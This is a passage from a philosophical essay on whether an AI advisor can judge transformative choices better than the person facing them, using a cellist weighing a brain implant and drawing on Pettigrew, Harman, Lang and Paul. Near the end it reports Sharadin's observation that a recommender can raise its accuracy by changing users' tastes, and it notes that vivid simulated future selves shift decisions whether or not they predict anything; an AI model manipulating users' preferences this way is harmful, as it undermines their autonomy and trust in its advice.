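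The most developed proposal for predicting one person's values comes from medicine. Doctors sometimes must choose a treatment for a patient who can no longer say what she wants. A *patient preference predictor* would estimate her wishes from those of people with similar demographic, clinical and psychosocial characteristics. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, which Villiger discusses at length. It would also use the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media, so that its predictions reflect what she herself wants. Other writers have suggested that competent patients might consult it when they are unsure what is best for them, and one has suggested that it might help to justify overruling a competent patient whose decision conflicts with her deeper commitments.

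Villiger argues that such a predictor faces a dilemma. Suppose it has data on how often someone watches baby videos. It can't infer from this how she would value parenthood without a generalisation, for example that people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. That generalisation comes from data about other people. Her own data only place her in a narrower group, and the prediction is still based on that group's values.

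The predictor could instead generalise from her own past. If she has always chosen vanilla ice cream over strawberry, it can predict that she will choose vanilla again. But if she has never been a parent, none of her past choices resemble becoming one. If she usually ends up valuing the things she wrote about most warmly beforehand, the predictor could apply that pattern to parenthood. Villiger asks why warm words should be a guide if the person writing them could not know the value of what she was writing about. So a prediction rests either on other people's values about parenthood or on her own values about other things.

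For Ana, the system could look up earlier recipients who had played an instrument for twenty years and belonged to a quartet, and see how they felt. Or it could search her messages and find that she soon came to like the last two big changes she had dreaded. But there is no record of Ana herself valuing life with the implant.

### Is an accurate prediction enough?

One reply is that the source of a prediction doesn't matter as long as the prediction is accurate. An anaesthetist predicts how Ana will react to a drug from her weight, age and blood tests, using rules that researchers derived from other patients. The prediction is still about Ana's body. If a preference predictor is equally reliable about how content people will be, the origin of its rules does not seem to disqualify it.

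Villiger answers that even if the predicted values are accurate, Ana would still have to know whether her present or her transformed self would value the outcome this way. A system might also predict the shift in her values, but the person she would become would still be a stranger to her, and she could not learn from any prediction how much weight that person's preferences deserve.

These difficulties are real, but they concern whether Ana can move from the forecast to a decision. Villiger has already granted that the forecast is accurate, and so has granted premise 1. His dilemma shows that the system cannot look up Ana's own valuation of the new life. It doesn't show that the system's estimate must be worse than hers, since she can't look up that valuation either.

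The part of the dilemma about Ana's own record also seems hasty. Researchers could test whether warm words beforehand predict later satisfaction. They could collect what earlier recipients wrote before the operation, use it to predict how each would rate life afterwards, and compare the predictions with the actual ratings. The warm words might predict well even though none of the writers knew what the change would be like, perhaps because enthusiastic people adapt more easily. The same test would help with Villiger's question of what to do when the two sources of evidence conflict, since Ana could go by whichever had predicted better for people like her.

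His point about scales is harder to answer. A test of this kind can show that the system predicts ratings accurately, but not that a recipient's 6 out of 7 is worth more to Ana than what she would give up for it. This may not matter much when nearly all recipients say that their lives improved, as with the Mystery Closet. When the reports are mixed, the result can depend on numbers that nobody knows how to compare.

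### How well people forecast their own feelings

Premise 1 is comparative, so it also matters how well Ana could do alone. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice*, tested this with speed dates. They asked 25 female students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written. The others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large as the first group's. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, and again a stranger's reaction was a better guide than information about the event. Most participants expected the information to be the better guide.

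The studies are small, and a five-minute date is not transformative or a new kind of experience for the women. They also measured enjoyment, which is at most part of what makes a life better. Still, the result is some evidence against the view that imagining an experience is the best way to predict it. The women who knew something about the man had material for imagining the date, but they predicted their enjoyment less accurately than those who had only a single number.

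*Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) summarises several reasons psychologists have proposed for such errors. People focus on one feature of the future and forget the rest, they overlook their capacity to cope, and they assume that their current state will last. Ana might make all three mistakes at once if she imagines how an evening without the cello would feel to her now.

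Research on illness and disability is closer to her case because the changes are large and lasting. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis and colleagues (2005) gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people, who reported their moods repeatedly over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy than the healthy people. Yet healthy people predicted that they would feel much worse if they were patients.

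People do not adapt to everything. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used large surveys that followed the same people for years to compare 679 Germans and 272 Britons before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction with life fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the sample and severity, and recovered little afterwards. The two studies differ in the conditions they cover and in what they measure. The difference in measures matters because a person can be in a good mood most of the day and still judge that her life has gone worse. An advisor that predicts Ana will be "happy" after losing her hand should say whether it means her mood or her judgment of her life.

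Together, these studies support premise 1 where there are good records of how people fared. Ana's imagination is probably a poor guide to her later mood, and a system with records of how similar people felt should usually predict it better. The support is weaker for predicting how she will judge her life overall, and the studies are no evidence that a system can make either prediction without such records.

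### Talking to a simulated future self

Some researchers hope that AI can help people imagine life after a change, as well as predict it. They would build a *digital twin* of a person, for example by training a language model on her personal data, and then simulate the change in the twin. Someone considering parenthood could talk to a simulated version of herself that has been a parent for years, which might, in principle, make her future self feel less like a stranger.

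Villiger doubts that it would. Accurate twins are far from feasible yet, and parenthood is particularly hard to simulate because so much depends on the child. Even a good twin only imitates someone who has had the experience. He sees no reason to think that talking to it would work better than talking to a real parent who used to be much like you.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether such conversations influence decisions. They recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, who each described two options for a decision they hadn't yet made, mostly about education, work or where to live. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five groups. A control group thought the decision over as they normally would. Two groups talked to one simulated self, thirty years older, who had taken option A in one group and option B in the other. A fourth group talked to both of these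 selves, and a fifth also talked to one who had taken an option the system had invented. The simulated selves had the participants' own aged faces and cloned voices, and participants talked to them for at least seven minutes.

Among participants who met both selves, 13 of 38 (34.2%) switched between their options, compared with 4 of 37 (10.8%) in the control group (p = 0.015). In the group offered a new option, 20.0% chose it, while 2.7% of the control group chose something other than A or B (p = 0.019). The groups that met a single self also moved toward the option that self had taken. These results were not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.068 and p = 0.054), although the paper's summary calls the effect significant. The control group could move on whenever they felt ready, so some of the difference might come from spending longer on the decision.

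The experiment doesn't show that the simulations were accurate. The researchers instructed the system to describe how each choice could turn out well, and they say the results are meant to help people imagine their futures, not to predict them. A participant who met two simulated selves therefore heard from two people who were pleased with their lives. Nobody will know for thirty years how the real lives compare. For premise 1, the experiment is mainly a reason for caution, because it suggests that a vivid and friendly simulation can change people's minds whether or not it predicts anything. If Ana's system offered her a conversation with a contented, unmusical Ana, she would be wise to ask first how the system had created that simulation.

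### The first recipients

The reply from testimony works best when many people have already made the change. But the first person to enter the Mystery Closet has no reports to rely on. Ana would be in this position if she were among the first healthy people to have the implant.

There would still be some evidence. Dougherty and colleagues count resemblance to familiar experiences as a source of evidence, alongside testimony and watching how others behave. The system could draw on what is known about memory, on drugs that affect motivation, on people who lost interest in music after an illness, and on reports from patients with brain implants. But a paralysed man's delight at moving a cursor again is poor evidence of how a healthy cellist would feel about losing her wish to play. This is an extreme form of Moss's problem about groups, because everyone who has experience of an implant belongs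 to a different group from Ana.

The first reports from healthy recipients would help, but less than one might expect. Even if one recipient in twenty would come to regret the implant, there would be a 21% chance of seeing no regrets among the first thirty (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). Those thirty would also be volunteers, who are presumably more enthusiastic than Ana, and they could report only on the months since their operations, not on how the implant feels after twenty years.

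Ana could still use Pettigrew's method and spread her probabilities over a range of utilities. But her probabilities and the system's would no longer come from a record of people who had made the change. If the system still gave the implant a 0.9 chance of being good for her, she should ask where that figure came from. The system would probably know much more than she does about the surgery and about memory, but it might know only a little more, or no more, about how she would feel once she no longer wanted to play.

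## Present values against the values the change would produce

To test premise 2, suppose the system perfectly forecasts Ana's life with and without the implant. It still has to judge which life would be better for her, and her present and later selves would rank the two differently.

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, treats "someone led a prudent life" as a factual claim that we check against that person's own concept of the good. But he points out that people's values change throughout their lives, and that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept at another.

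Suppose Ana now rates life with the implant at 40 and life without it at 60. If she has the operation, she will later rate her life with it at 90. If she doesn't, she will still rate her life at 60.

### The view that present values decide

The simplest answer is that Ana should use the values she has when she decides. She prefers 60 to 40, so she declines. On this view, the later 90 matters only as much as she now cares about being content, and her present 40 already includes that.

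A thought experiment usually credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the goals of AI systems, supports this view. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and can foresee that he would kill people if he took the pill. Telling him how much he would enjoy killing once he had taken it wouldn't change his mind.

Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (manuscript 2018, book 2019) retells Derek Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman, using a young socialist count named Pyotr who is due to inherit vast estates. Pyotr signs a document that will give the land to the peasants when his father dies. He has seen other young socialists lose their ideals, so he arranges that only his wife, Anna, can cancel the document, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, after he has become bourgeois and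 his father has died, he asks her to cancel it.

Parfit expected us to agree that Anna should refuse. This is puzzling, because someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Parfit's explanation was that the older man is, in an ethically important sense, not the person Anna made the promise to.

It is hard to disagree with Gandhi or Anna, but the earlier values in their stories are also the better ones, and other people's lives or livelihoods depend on them. We may not agree with them because those values came first. Suppose someone offers a violent man a pill that would make him gentle. By his present values he should refuse it, yet he seems to have a good reason to take it. Or suppose Pyotr starts out greedy and makes Anna promise to stop him if he ever becomes generous. Few people would want her to keep that promise. Ana's choice is different, since losing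 interest in the cello is not morally worse than continuing to play it.

Parfit's explanation is still somewhat persuasive in Ana's case. If the woman with the implant would be, in an important sense, someone else, then that woman's contentment gives Ana less reason to have the operation, just as a stranger's love of living in your house would give you little reason to move out.

### Changing one's values on purpose

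The main objection to letting present values decide is that people often try to change what they value, and this seems reasonable. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time. Giang would still like to care a little less about seriousness and a little more about frivolity, and he expects this to happen if he spends more time with his friend Gail.

Someone who thinks the choice should rest on present values can accept this, since one of Giang's present values is about what he values. But Pettigrew warns against letting such higher-order wishes settle the matter, because they could then override everything else a person cares about. Ana might wish she were a little less obsessed with the cello, but it wouldn't follow that she should give it up.

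Agnes Callard's account of aspiration is a more serious challenge. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon* (Lang 2025) applies it to AI advisors. An aspirant is trying to acquire a value that she does not yet fully grasp. Suppose Ana, as a beginner, spent months listening to Bach's cello suites without hearing much in them, because she suspected she was missing something. She couldn't justify those months by her love of Bach, because she didn't love Bach yet. Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic". Part of such a reason appeals to the person as she is now, and she can fully understand the rest only after she has changed.

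The young Ana was still acting on a present desire to appreciate Bach, but she couldn't yet tell how much that appreciation was worth. She relied on her later self to be the better judge, which seems reasonable. So a person's present values do not always deserve the final say.

But Ana's implant does not fit this account well. Callard thinks that other people can help an aspirant but cannot do the work for her. A mentor, in a phrase Lang quotes, cannot "implant a love of music". The aspirant learns more about the value as she goes and can stop if it disappoints her, whereas Ana's values would change while she slept. More importantly, Ana has no inkling that indifference to music is worth having. In the milder version of the story, she does want a better memory, and that wish could be part of an aspiration to become a historian, for example. Even then, losing her interest in music would be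 a side effect, not something she aspires to.

### Rating a life while leading it

Another approach ignores what Ana thinks of lives she isn't leading. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, asks what is best for a person whose preferences depend on what she chooses. His example is someone who knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. If she tries to follow her future preferences, she will regret either choice. Bykvist's solution is to count only how a person feels about a life when she is leading it.

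Suppose a woman would rate marriage 5 and single life 7 if she were married, but marriage 8 and single life 3 if she were single. She gives the 7 and the 8 to lives she isn't leading at the time. If we drop those two ratings, marriage gets 5 and single life gets 3, so she should marry, even though she will then wish she hadn't.

Applied to Ana, this approach favours the implant by 90 to 60. Her present 40 doesn't count because she gives it to a life she is not leading. The approach is even-handed, since it also excludes whatever Ana with the implant might think of an evening spent practising scales.

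Bykvist's view has the uncomfortable result that taking the pill is prudent if the murderous Gandhi would be more satisfied with his life than the peaceful one. Bykvist could fairly answer that he is asking only what is good for the person who chooses, and that morality forbids the pill anyway. Ana cannot appeal to morality in this way, so she has to ask whether a high rating from someone with different values shows that *her* life has gone well. The answer depends partly on how far later endorsement is evidence of a good change.

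Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that a theory of well-being risks incoherence if it accepts two natural ideas, that a person's desires determine what is good for her and that her preferences determine what is better for her. Suppose a woman likes being married while she is married, though she would prefer to be single, and hates being single while she is single. Her desires in each life make marriage good for her and single life bad, but her preference while married makes single life better, so the theory implies that a bad life is better for her than a good one.

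### Pettigrew's weighted sum

Pettigrew thinks both present and later values should count. He treats a person as a group made up of her selves at different times, and the self who is deciding must choose for the whole group. She can use her present probabilities for what will happen, since they should already reflect everything she has learned. But her selves want different things, so Pettigrew takes a weighted average of their utilities.

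Let *w* be the weight Ana gives to her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − *w*. The two options then score:

With the implant: 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 50*w*

Without it: 60*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60

The implant wins if 90 − 50*w* is more than 60, so *w* must be below 0.6. If both selves count equally, it wins 65 to 60. If Ana gives her present self a weight of 0.8, it loses 50 to 60.

Pettigrew's example has the same structure. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. With her current values, she would find police work frustrating, but research on people's values suggests that police training makes recruits value conformity more. If she now rates police work 3 and conservation 5, but would rate police work 10 once in the job, she should join the police as long as the weight on her present self is below 5/7.

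Pettigrew argues for averaging because a compromise should not lie further from anyone's view than it has to. If one self rates a life 40 and another rates it 90, a compromise of 95 makes no sense, because 90 would be closer to both. Numbers from 40 to 90 avoid this problem, and each is a weighted average of the two ratings. He proves a similar result for selves who rate many outcomes at once.

The calculation still depends on the forecast. If there is only a 0.7 chance that the implant changes Ana's values, and otherwise she will go on rating life with it at 40, her later self's expected rating is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40 = 75. The calculation then favors the implant only if *w* is below about 0.43. The system can estimate the 0.7 probability, but Ana still needs a value for *w*.

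Her uncertainty in the milder version of the story also affects the result. If she now rates life with the implant at 55 instead of 40, it scores higher than life without it as long as *w* is below 6/7. For the artificial hand, *w* makes no difference, because her present and later selves would agree on the rating of each life.

### What could fix the weight

Pettigrew gives a reason not to weight past, present and future selves equally, though doing so may look like the fair default. Suppose a woman lives under an oppressive regime that she rates at 2. She can fight for a better society, which she would rate at 4, or she can adapt until she comes to like the regime. If one past, one present and one future self get equal weight, fighting scores 4 and adapting scores (2 + 2 + *k*)/3, where *k* is her rating of the regime after adapting. Equal weighting therefore implies that she should adapt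 if *k* is above 8. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and he notes that even in harmless cases we accuse people who adapt like this of selling out.

It is also unclear which selves to count. Pettigrew argues that a person may reasonably give weight to past selves whose sacrifices have benefited her. His example is Blandine, who spent years training for a career in music, giving up time with her friends to practise, then suddenly lost interest and took up physics. If Ana counts the younger self who learned the cello, assumes that self shares her present ratings, and weights all three selves equally, the implant scores (40 + 40 + 90)/3, or about 57, and loses. But if she counts a self for every year, with twenty years of playing behind her and thirty years to come, the implant scores 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70 and wins.

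Pettigrew suggests that the weights should reflect how closely a person's present self is connected to her other selves, an idea he takes from Parfit. Sacrifices, shared memories and beliefs, or shared values can connect selves. He adds that only values relevant to the decision should count. If Ana's later self still loves chocolate and votes the same way, those similarities add little to the connection between her selves when she is deciding about the cello.

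Pettigrew illustrates this with Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that by retirement he will want his children to have the money. If the weight given to the older Fernando's preferences were fixed, a strong enough objection from him would always win. On Pettigrew's proposal, that weight falls as his values move away from those of the younger Fernando, so the commitment stands.

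This works only if the later self's weight shrinks at least as fast as the gap between the two selves' ratings of the implant grows. Otherwise, the more enthusiastic Ana's later self is, the stronger the case for the implant becomes. The weighing favors the implant when the later self's weight is more than 20 divided by the gap. With a gap of 50, that weight has to exceed 0.4. If the later self rated the implant at 140, the gap would be 100 and the weight would only have to exceed 0.2. Ana can accept the attractive idea that closer selves deserve more weight and still not know how quickly to reduce the weight for more distant ones.

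Pettigrew finds almost no rational constraints on the weights and offers his suggestions only as things a person might reflect on when setting them. If he is right, the system could not know *w* better than Ana does. It could tell her that her decision depends on whether *w* is above or below 0.6, and it could estimate the weight she gave her future selves in earlier decisions, such as a move abroad. But she could still wonder whether she should give this future self the same weight.

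Premise 2 would be easier to defend if a single correct measure of a good life applied to both Anas, since the system might know more about that measure than Ana does. Pettigrew considers a view of this kind and rejects it as implausibly strong. Sunstein appeals more modestly to pleasure, purpose and variety of experience, which would give the system three things to assess. But the two Anas could agree that all three matter and still disagree about how to weigh purpose against pleasure.

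### Whether the two scales match

The calculation also assumes that Ana's 40 and her later self's 90 are on the same scale. The philosopher R. A. Briggs has questioned whether we can compare utilities between different selves of one person at all.

Pettigrew measures how much someone values an outcome by the risks she would take to get it. The worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 100. If Ana is indifferent between having a particular life for sure and a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome and a 60% chance of the worst, that life gets 40. The same test gives her later self a separate scale, and converting between the two scales raises the same problem as converting between different people's utilities.

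Pettigrew objects to stipulating that every self's worst outcome is equally bad and every self's best outcome equally good. His example is Michael, who keeps imagining ever more horrible ways for things to go. Each new horror becomes the bottom of his scale and pushes other outcomes up, so the scale assigns a higher value to a lemon ice cream even though he likes it no more than before.

A more promising idea is to look for something the operation would not change. Perhaps Ana will prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla exactly as much as she does now. That would show how large a point on the later scale is, but not where the scale starts. If the later scale starts 20 points too high, the 90 should be 70. The implant then scores 70 − 30*w*, which exceeds the 60 for life without it only if *w* is below a third. The 60 stays the same because, without the operation, Ana keeps her current values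 and scale.

Pettigrew proposes comparing a change in how much a person values something with a difference in value she already recognises. With the implant, Ana might judge that her opinion of this life has risen by exactly as much as she used to prefer playing in the quartet to having no friends. If that difference was 50 points on the old scale, her rating of this life has risen from 40 to 90 on that scale. Two such judgements, about different outcomes, are enough to align her old and new scales.

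But Ana needs the answer before the operation, when the self who could make the comparison doesn't exist yet. The system could collect such judgements from earlier recipients, but they would have to remember how strongly they once wanted things they no longer want. A person who has lost all interest in music may be a poor judge of how much it used to mean to her.

### The Anchoring Problem

An AI advisor that tries to help people live by their own values faces the same conflict. Lang imagines a personalised advisor that builds two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she would like to be. It then recommends whatever seems most likely to bring her closer to being that person. For example, if she is a lapsed vegetarian who hopes to give up meat again and a host offers her a meat dish, the advisor will probably suggest declining.

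Suppose she tells the advisor that this is no longer who she wants to be. Lang's Anchoring Problem is the difficulty of deciding how the advisor should respond. It can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, but if it always does this, it ignores real changes of mind. It can instead "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever values and aspirations she has at the moment, but an advisor that always does so helps her rationalise every lapse.

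Lang distinguishes three explanations for what the user says. The models may have been wrong about her from the start, her values may really have changed, or she may still hold the old values but disown them because they are hard to live up to. Saying that she *never* cared about something suggests a faulty model, while saying that she *no longer* cares suggests a change, but someone making excuses can say either and believe it. Lang therefore wants the advisor to favour the values the user endorses on reflection, while leaving them open to challenge, and to reason through apparent changes with her.

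Neither policy would lead the system to recommend Ana's implant. Playing the cello is among the values she has now, which the first policy protects, and the person she would like to become, whom the second policy follows, also plays. A system that recommends the implant because she will be glad of it is using values that she neither holds nor aspires to. It may be right to do so if Bykvist's approach is correct or if *w* is low enough, but it isn't helping her live by her own values.

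After the operation, the two policies would lead to different advice. An advisor that held to Ana's earlier values would keep reminding her to practise, even though she was content. One that followed her values as they changed would accept the new ones, and Lang counts transformative experiences among the things that can justify a radical change of course. But he also expects a user to be able to explain why her values have changed, and Ana's best explanation would be that she had an operation.

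There is also reason to be suspicious of any advisor that aims only at satisfaction. Villiger reports the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's observation that a system that predicts what people will like can become more accurate by changing their tastes as well as by learning them. If a streaming service keeps recommending the same kind of film to someone who finds it mediocre, she may come to enjoy it through exposure alone, and the recommendations will then look good. The implant could make the system's prediction of Ana's contentment come true in the same way, but much faster.

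## Does being glad afterwards show the change was good?

The system's most persuasive remark is probably that Ana will be glad she got the implant. People often decide things this way. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This looks like good reasoning, and the argument for the implant seems to have the same form.

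Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise. A person can have this preference without feeling happy, so the system is predicting more than Ana's mood.

### From later gladness to a present reason

Spelled out in Ana's words, the argument is:

1. If I get the implant, I will later prefer having got it.
2. That preference will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
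3. If I can foresee that I will reasonably prefer something, at a time when I am no worse at judging facts and values than I am now, I should prefer it now.
4. So I should now prefer to get the implant.
5. So I should get it.

The preference has to be reasonable because gladness is sometimes no evidence that a choice was good. Harman imagines a drug that warps its user's perceptions, so that she makes terrible choices and is delighted with them. Someone who knew this would not take the drug on the grounds that she would later be glad she had.

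Harman calls the third step "Reflection for Desires", and it resembles a principle about belief. If you know that by this evening you will reasonably be 80% confident of rain on Saturday, and no worse informed than you are now, you should arguably be 80% confident already. You would be treating your later self as an expert, much as Elga treats his weather forecaster. Harman grants that this may be right for beliefs, because the aim of belief is always the truth, and the truth stays the same. But she argues that what it is reasonable to prefer can change without anyone learning anything new, because people come to love someone they didn't love before.

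Harman's clearest example is a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and reasonably won't wish she had waited, even if she recognises that her life would have gone much better if she had. But there is no child for her to love yet, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer conceiving now, and she should wait. Harman's other main example is a couple who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they will love the deaf adult the baby becomes. Harman believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which many people dispute, but her objection to the principle needs only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer declining the implant, even though they can foresee that they will be glad they declined it.

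Ana wouldn't be gaining a child, but Harman thinks the principle also fails for a man considering joining the army reserves in peacetime. He now likes his tendency to challenge authority, but he knows the army would make him tough and respectful and that he would come to value those traits. One objection is that Harman has found exceptions only where people love someone. She replies that once the general principle is false, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. This is a bit quick, since a principle with one well-understood exception can still be a good guide elsewhere. But Ana's case is close to the exception. She would be attached to whatever she had built with her new mind, and she might be unable to see herself in a woman who spends her evenings practising scales. Harman counts both attachment to a person and inability to identify with who one would have been among the things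 that defeat this kind of reasoning.

Harman still thinks the reasoning is usually good. Working on the paper was the better choice, and she would be glad of it for that reason. So Ana should ask why she would be glad. If it would be because she finally understood her own finances and remembered her friends' troubles, her gladness would be some evidence in the implant's favor. It would be much weaker evidence if she were glad only because she no longer minded what she had lost.

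### Glad either way

If Ana refuses the implant, she will keep her present values, and by those values she prefers life without it, so she will be glad she refused. The system could truthfully have told her this too, and by the same argument she should refuse.

Harman argues that being glad either way doesn't mean she can't go wrong, because the fourteen-year-old will also be glad whichever she does, and yet only waiting is reasonable. Asking which choice would leave a person *more* glad doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who can barely make ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad she was prudent. The stronger feeling comes from love, and it doesn't show that having the fifth child was a good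 idea. Similarly, even if Ana would be far more enthusiastic about having changed than satisfied at having refused, that wouldn't settle whether she should change.

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses the advisor's version of the argument, "you'll be glad I did it", mainly as it applies to parents deciding for their children. She repeats a supposedly true story about an old clown from the Fratellini family who was explaining on French television why good young clowns had become rare. He said that his father had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and he blessed his father for it. The father could perhaps have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified breaking his son's legs.

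Howard doesn't share Harman's view that deafness is worse than hearing, and she thinks that parents who decline a cochlear implant may be making the right decision for a bad reason. She thinks the mistake is to consider only the attitudes that one option would produce, because predicted attitudes can help justify a decision only if we consider all the relevant futures. A boy with sound legs would presumably have been glad that his father left them alone. Ana is an adult and can consent, but an advisor that tells her only how glad she would be after following its recommendation leaves out how she would feel if she chose otherwise.

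Being glad afterwards can be much weaker evidence that a change was good if the change also alters people's standards. Suppose Ana again starts with a probability of 0.3 that a change would be good for her. If the change is a new job, perhaps 95% of people are glad when it was good for them and 30% are glad when it wasn't. Learning that she would be glad should then raise her probability to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.21), or about 0.58. But suppose the implant changes people's standards so much that 90% are glad even when it was bad for them, compared with 95% when it was good. Her probability then rises only to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63), or about 0.31. A forecast of regret would be more informative, because 10% regret the implant when it was bad for them and only 5% when it was good. It would lower her probability to about 0.18.

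### Adaptive preferences

People can also come to prefer what they have because they cannot get anything else, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, which Harman describes as taking a worse option to be better because one can't escape it. Ana's later approval of her artificial hand could easily be one. The hand would leave her tastes and convictions much the same, so her approval should be better evidence than approval of the brain implant. But nobody could give her old hand back, and she might persuade herself that she never much liked it.

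This suspicion is easy to abuse. When deaf people say that they prefer their lives to hearing ones, others sometimes dismiss the preference as adaptive. Elizabeth Barnes criticised this dismissal in a 2009 paper that Harman discusses. Calling a preference adaptive in this sense assumes that the person has the worse option, so the label cannot be evidence that she does. Anyone who assumes that deafness is a misfortune could use the label to discard every report to the contrary.

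Like the people Barnes criticises, Harman thinks a deaf person's gladness doesn't show that deafness is as good as hearing. But her argument doesn't assume that the deaf person is deceiving herself. It can be reasonable to value a trait that has shaped one's character, whether or not it is worse to have it. This is consistent with her later defence of relying on people's testimony about the value of their own lives. A person may be able to tell us reliably how well her life is going, but little about whether a very different life would have gone better. Ana should therefore believe contented recipients when they describe their lives, but ask for other evidence when they compare those lives with the ones they gave up.

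### A device that makes you approve of it

Suppose a surgeon offers to implant a device whose only effect is to make its owner prefer having it. The prediction "you will be glad you did it" is certain to come true, but it gives nobody a reason to have the operation. Everyone who gets the device is glad of it, so their gladness is not evidence that the change was good.

A manufacturer could add this device to any other modification. An implant that ended Ana's interest in music and did nothing for her memory could then have the same record of satisfied recipients as the one the system recommends. Something partly similar could happen with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes send electrical impulses to a chosen part of the brain. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, point out that a patient who controls her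 own stimulator may keep stimulating a region involved in reward because it is rewarding. Her persistence therefore doesn't show that she values the result.

Education, recovery from illness and falling in love also tend to leave people pleased with the change, and we don't usually think their approval is worthless. It is surprisingly hard to say how the device differs from these.

One suggestion is that a student can follow the reasons for the change as it happens. Maslen and colleagues discuss a similar distinction, drawn by Focquaert and Schermer, between changes a person takes an active part in, such as talking therapy, and changes she undergoes passively. If a stimulator alters her desires at once, she cannot consider each change and accept or reject it. But people fall in love without being persuaded by reasons, and a drug can lift a depression without giving the patient any. Maslen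 and colleagues add that stimulation might make a patient better able to govern herself, for instance by helping her resist a compulsion to starve.

Perhaps it is enough for the present self to see the point of the result, even if she cannot follow each step towards it. A depressed man can see why he would want to enjoy his breakfast again. Ana's implant only partly passes this test, because she can see the point of a better memory, but no one has given her a reason to want indifference to music.

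Another suggestion is that good approval lasts even after the person learns what caused it. Someone who learns that she loves Bach because of a charismatic teacher will usually go on loving Bach. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) reports that David DeGrazia proposes a similar condition for autonomous choices about what sort of person to be. The person must identify with her preference, and that identification must not result mainly from influences she would find alienating on careful reflection.

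But a thorough designer would make the device's owner approve of the way she came to approve. She could then learn exactly how the device works and still be glad she has it. Pugh and colleagues report a related objection from Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope, who argue that telling a person to reflect does little to help her work out which of her desires are authentic, because she needs to know whether she can trust the reflection. If Ana reflects before the operation, the device cannot influence the result, but the test then relies on her present values, and the defender of the implant will say that those values are what is in dispute.

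People who haven't undergone the change could provide a check. de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, cite a study of 40 Parkinson's patients in which relatives found the patients more impulsive and less thoughtful after brain stimulation surgery, but the patients themselves didn't report these changes. As de Haan and colleagues remark, a drunk person is unlikely to see anything wrong with being drunk. But observers' own interests can bias their judgment. The other members of Ana's quartet would lose their cellist, which might make them more critical of her new personality.

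None of these tests is decisive, but education usually passes them all, while the approval device fails them all unless its designer has rigged the one about causes. The more of these tests Ana's predicted approval fails, the less weight she can reasonably give it.

### The paradox of empathy

Unchanged observers may also be missing something. If a change gives people access to a new kind of evidence, those who haven't changed cannot assess it. They could try to see things as the changed people do, but Paul argues in a draft paper, *The Paradox of Empathy*, that this can be dangerous.

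She alters the story of Ulysses and the Sirens so that the song no longer sinks ships. Those who hear it are changed forever. They say it brought them a deep truth, while everyone else thinks it ruined their minds, and there is no neutral way to settle the matter. Ulysses wants to know what the song could teach him, but he fears that ordinary life would never satisfy him again. He cannot test this fear by hearing the song or by imagining it accurately, because imagining it would change him in the same way as hearing it.

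The paradox is that someone who cares about the truth should be open to possible evidence, but opening herself to it may change how she judges evidence. Paul also describes a moral version, in which compassion requires understanding another person's outlook from the inside, but doing so may corrupt one's moral judgement.

Paul's main illustration is a religious sceptic. A believer invites him to worship and try to see the world as believers do, since otherwise he cannot assess what they claim to experience. He refuses because he is afraid of becoming someone who counts as evidence what he now regards as an illusion, not because he fears evidence that would persuade him by his present standards. Paul thinks this refusal may be rational, and that the believer may have an equally good reason to avoid the sceptic's outlook. She calls this conclusion repugnant but says she has no plausible counter-argument.

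By this argument, both the believer and the sceptic should keep their current views, although at most one of them is right about God. A member of a closed sect could also use it to avoid outsiders. This suggests that the argument is a poor guide to what is true. Paul's defence of the sceptic ultimately rests on self-preservation. On her view, a person can imagine living as her ordinary future selves. If she cannot imagine living as some possible self, that self is alien to her, and this matters more than gathering evidence.

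This defence may still suit Ana, who is deciding about herself and not about God. Paul returns to her example of a chip that gives its owner a new sense, but this version also irreversibly takes away the owner's sight. Most recipients are enthusiastic, though some are disappointed. Someone might decline the chip without expecting to be unhappy with it or being prejudiced against those who accept, simply because she chooses not to become a person whose point of view she cannot share. Ana could decline for the same reason.

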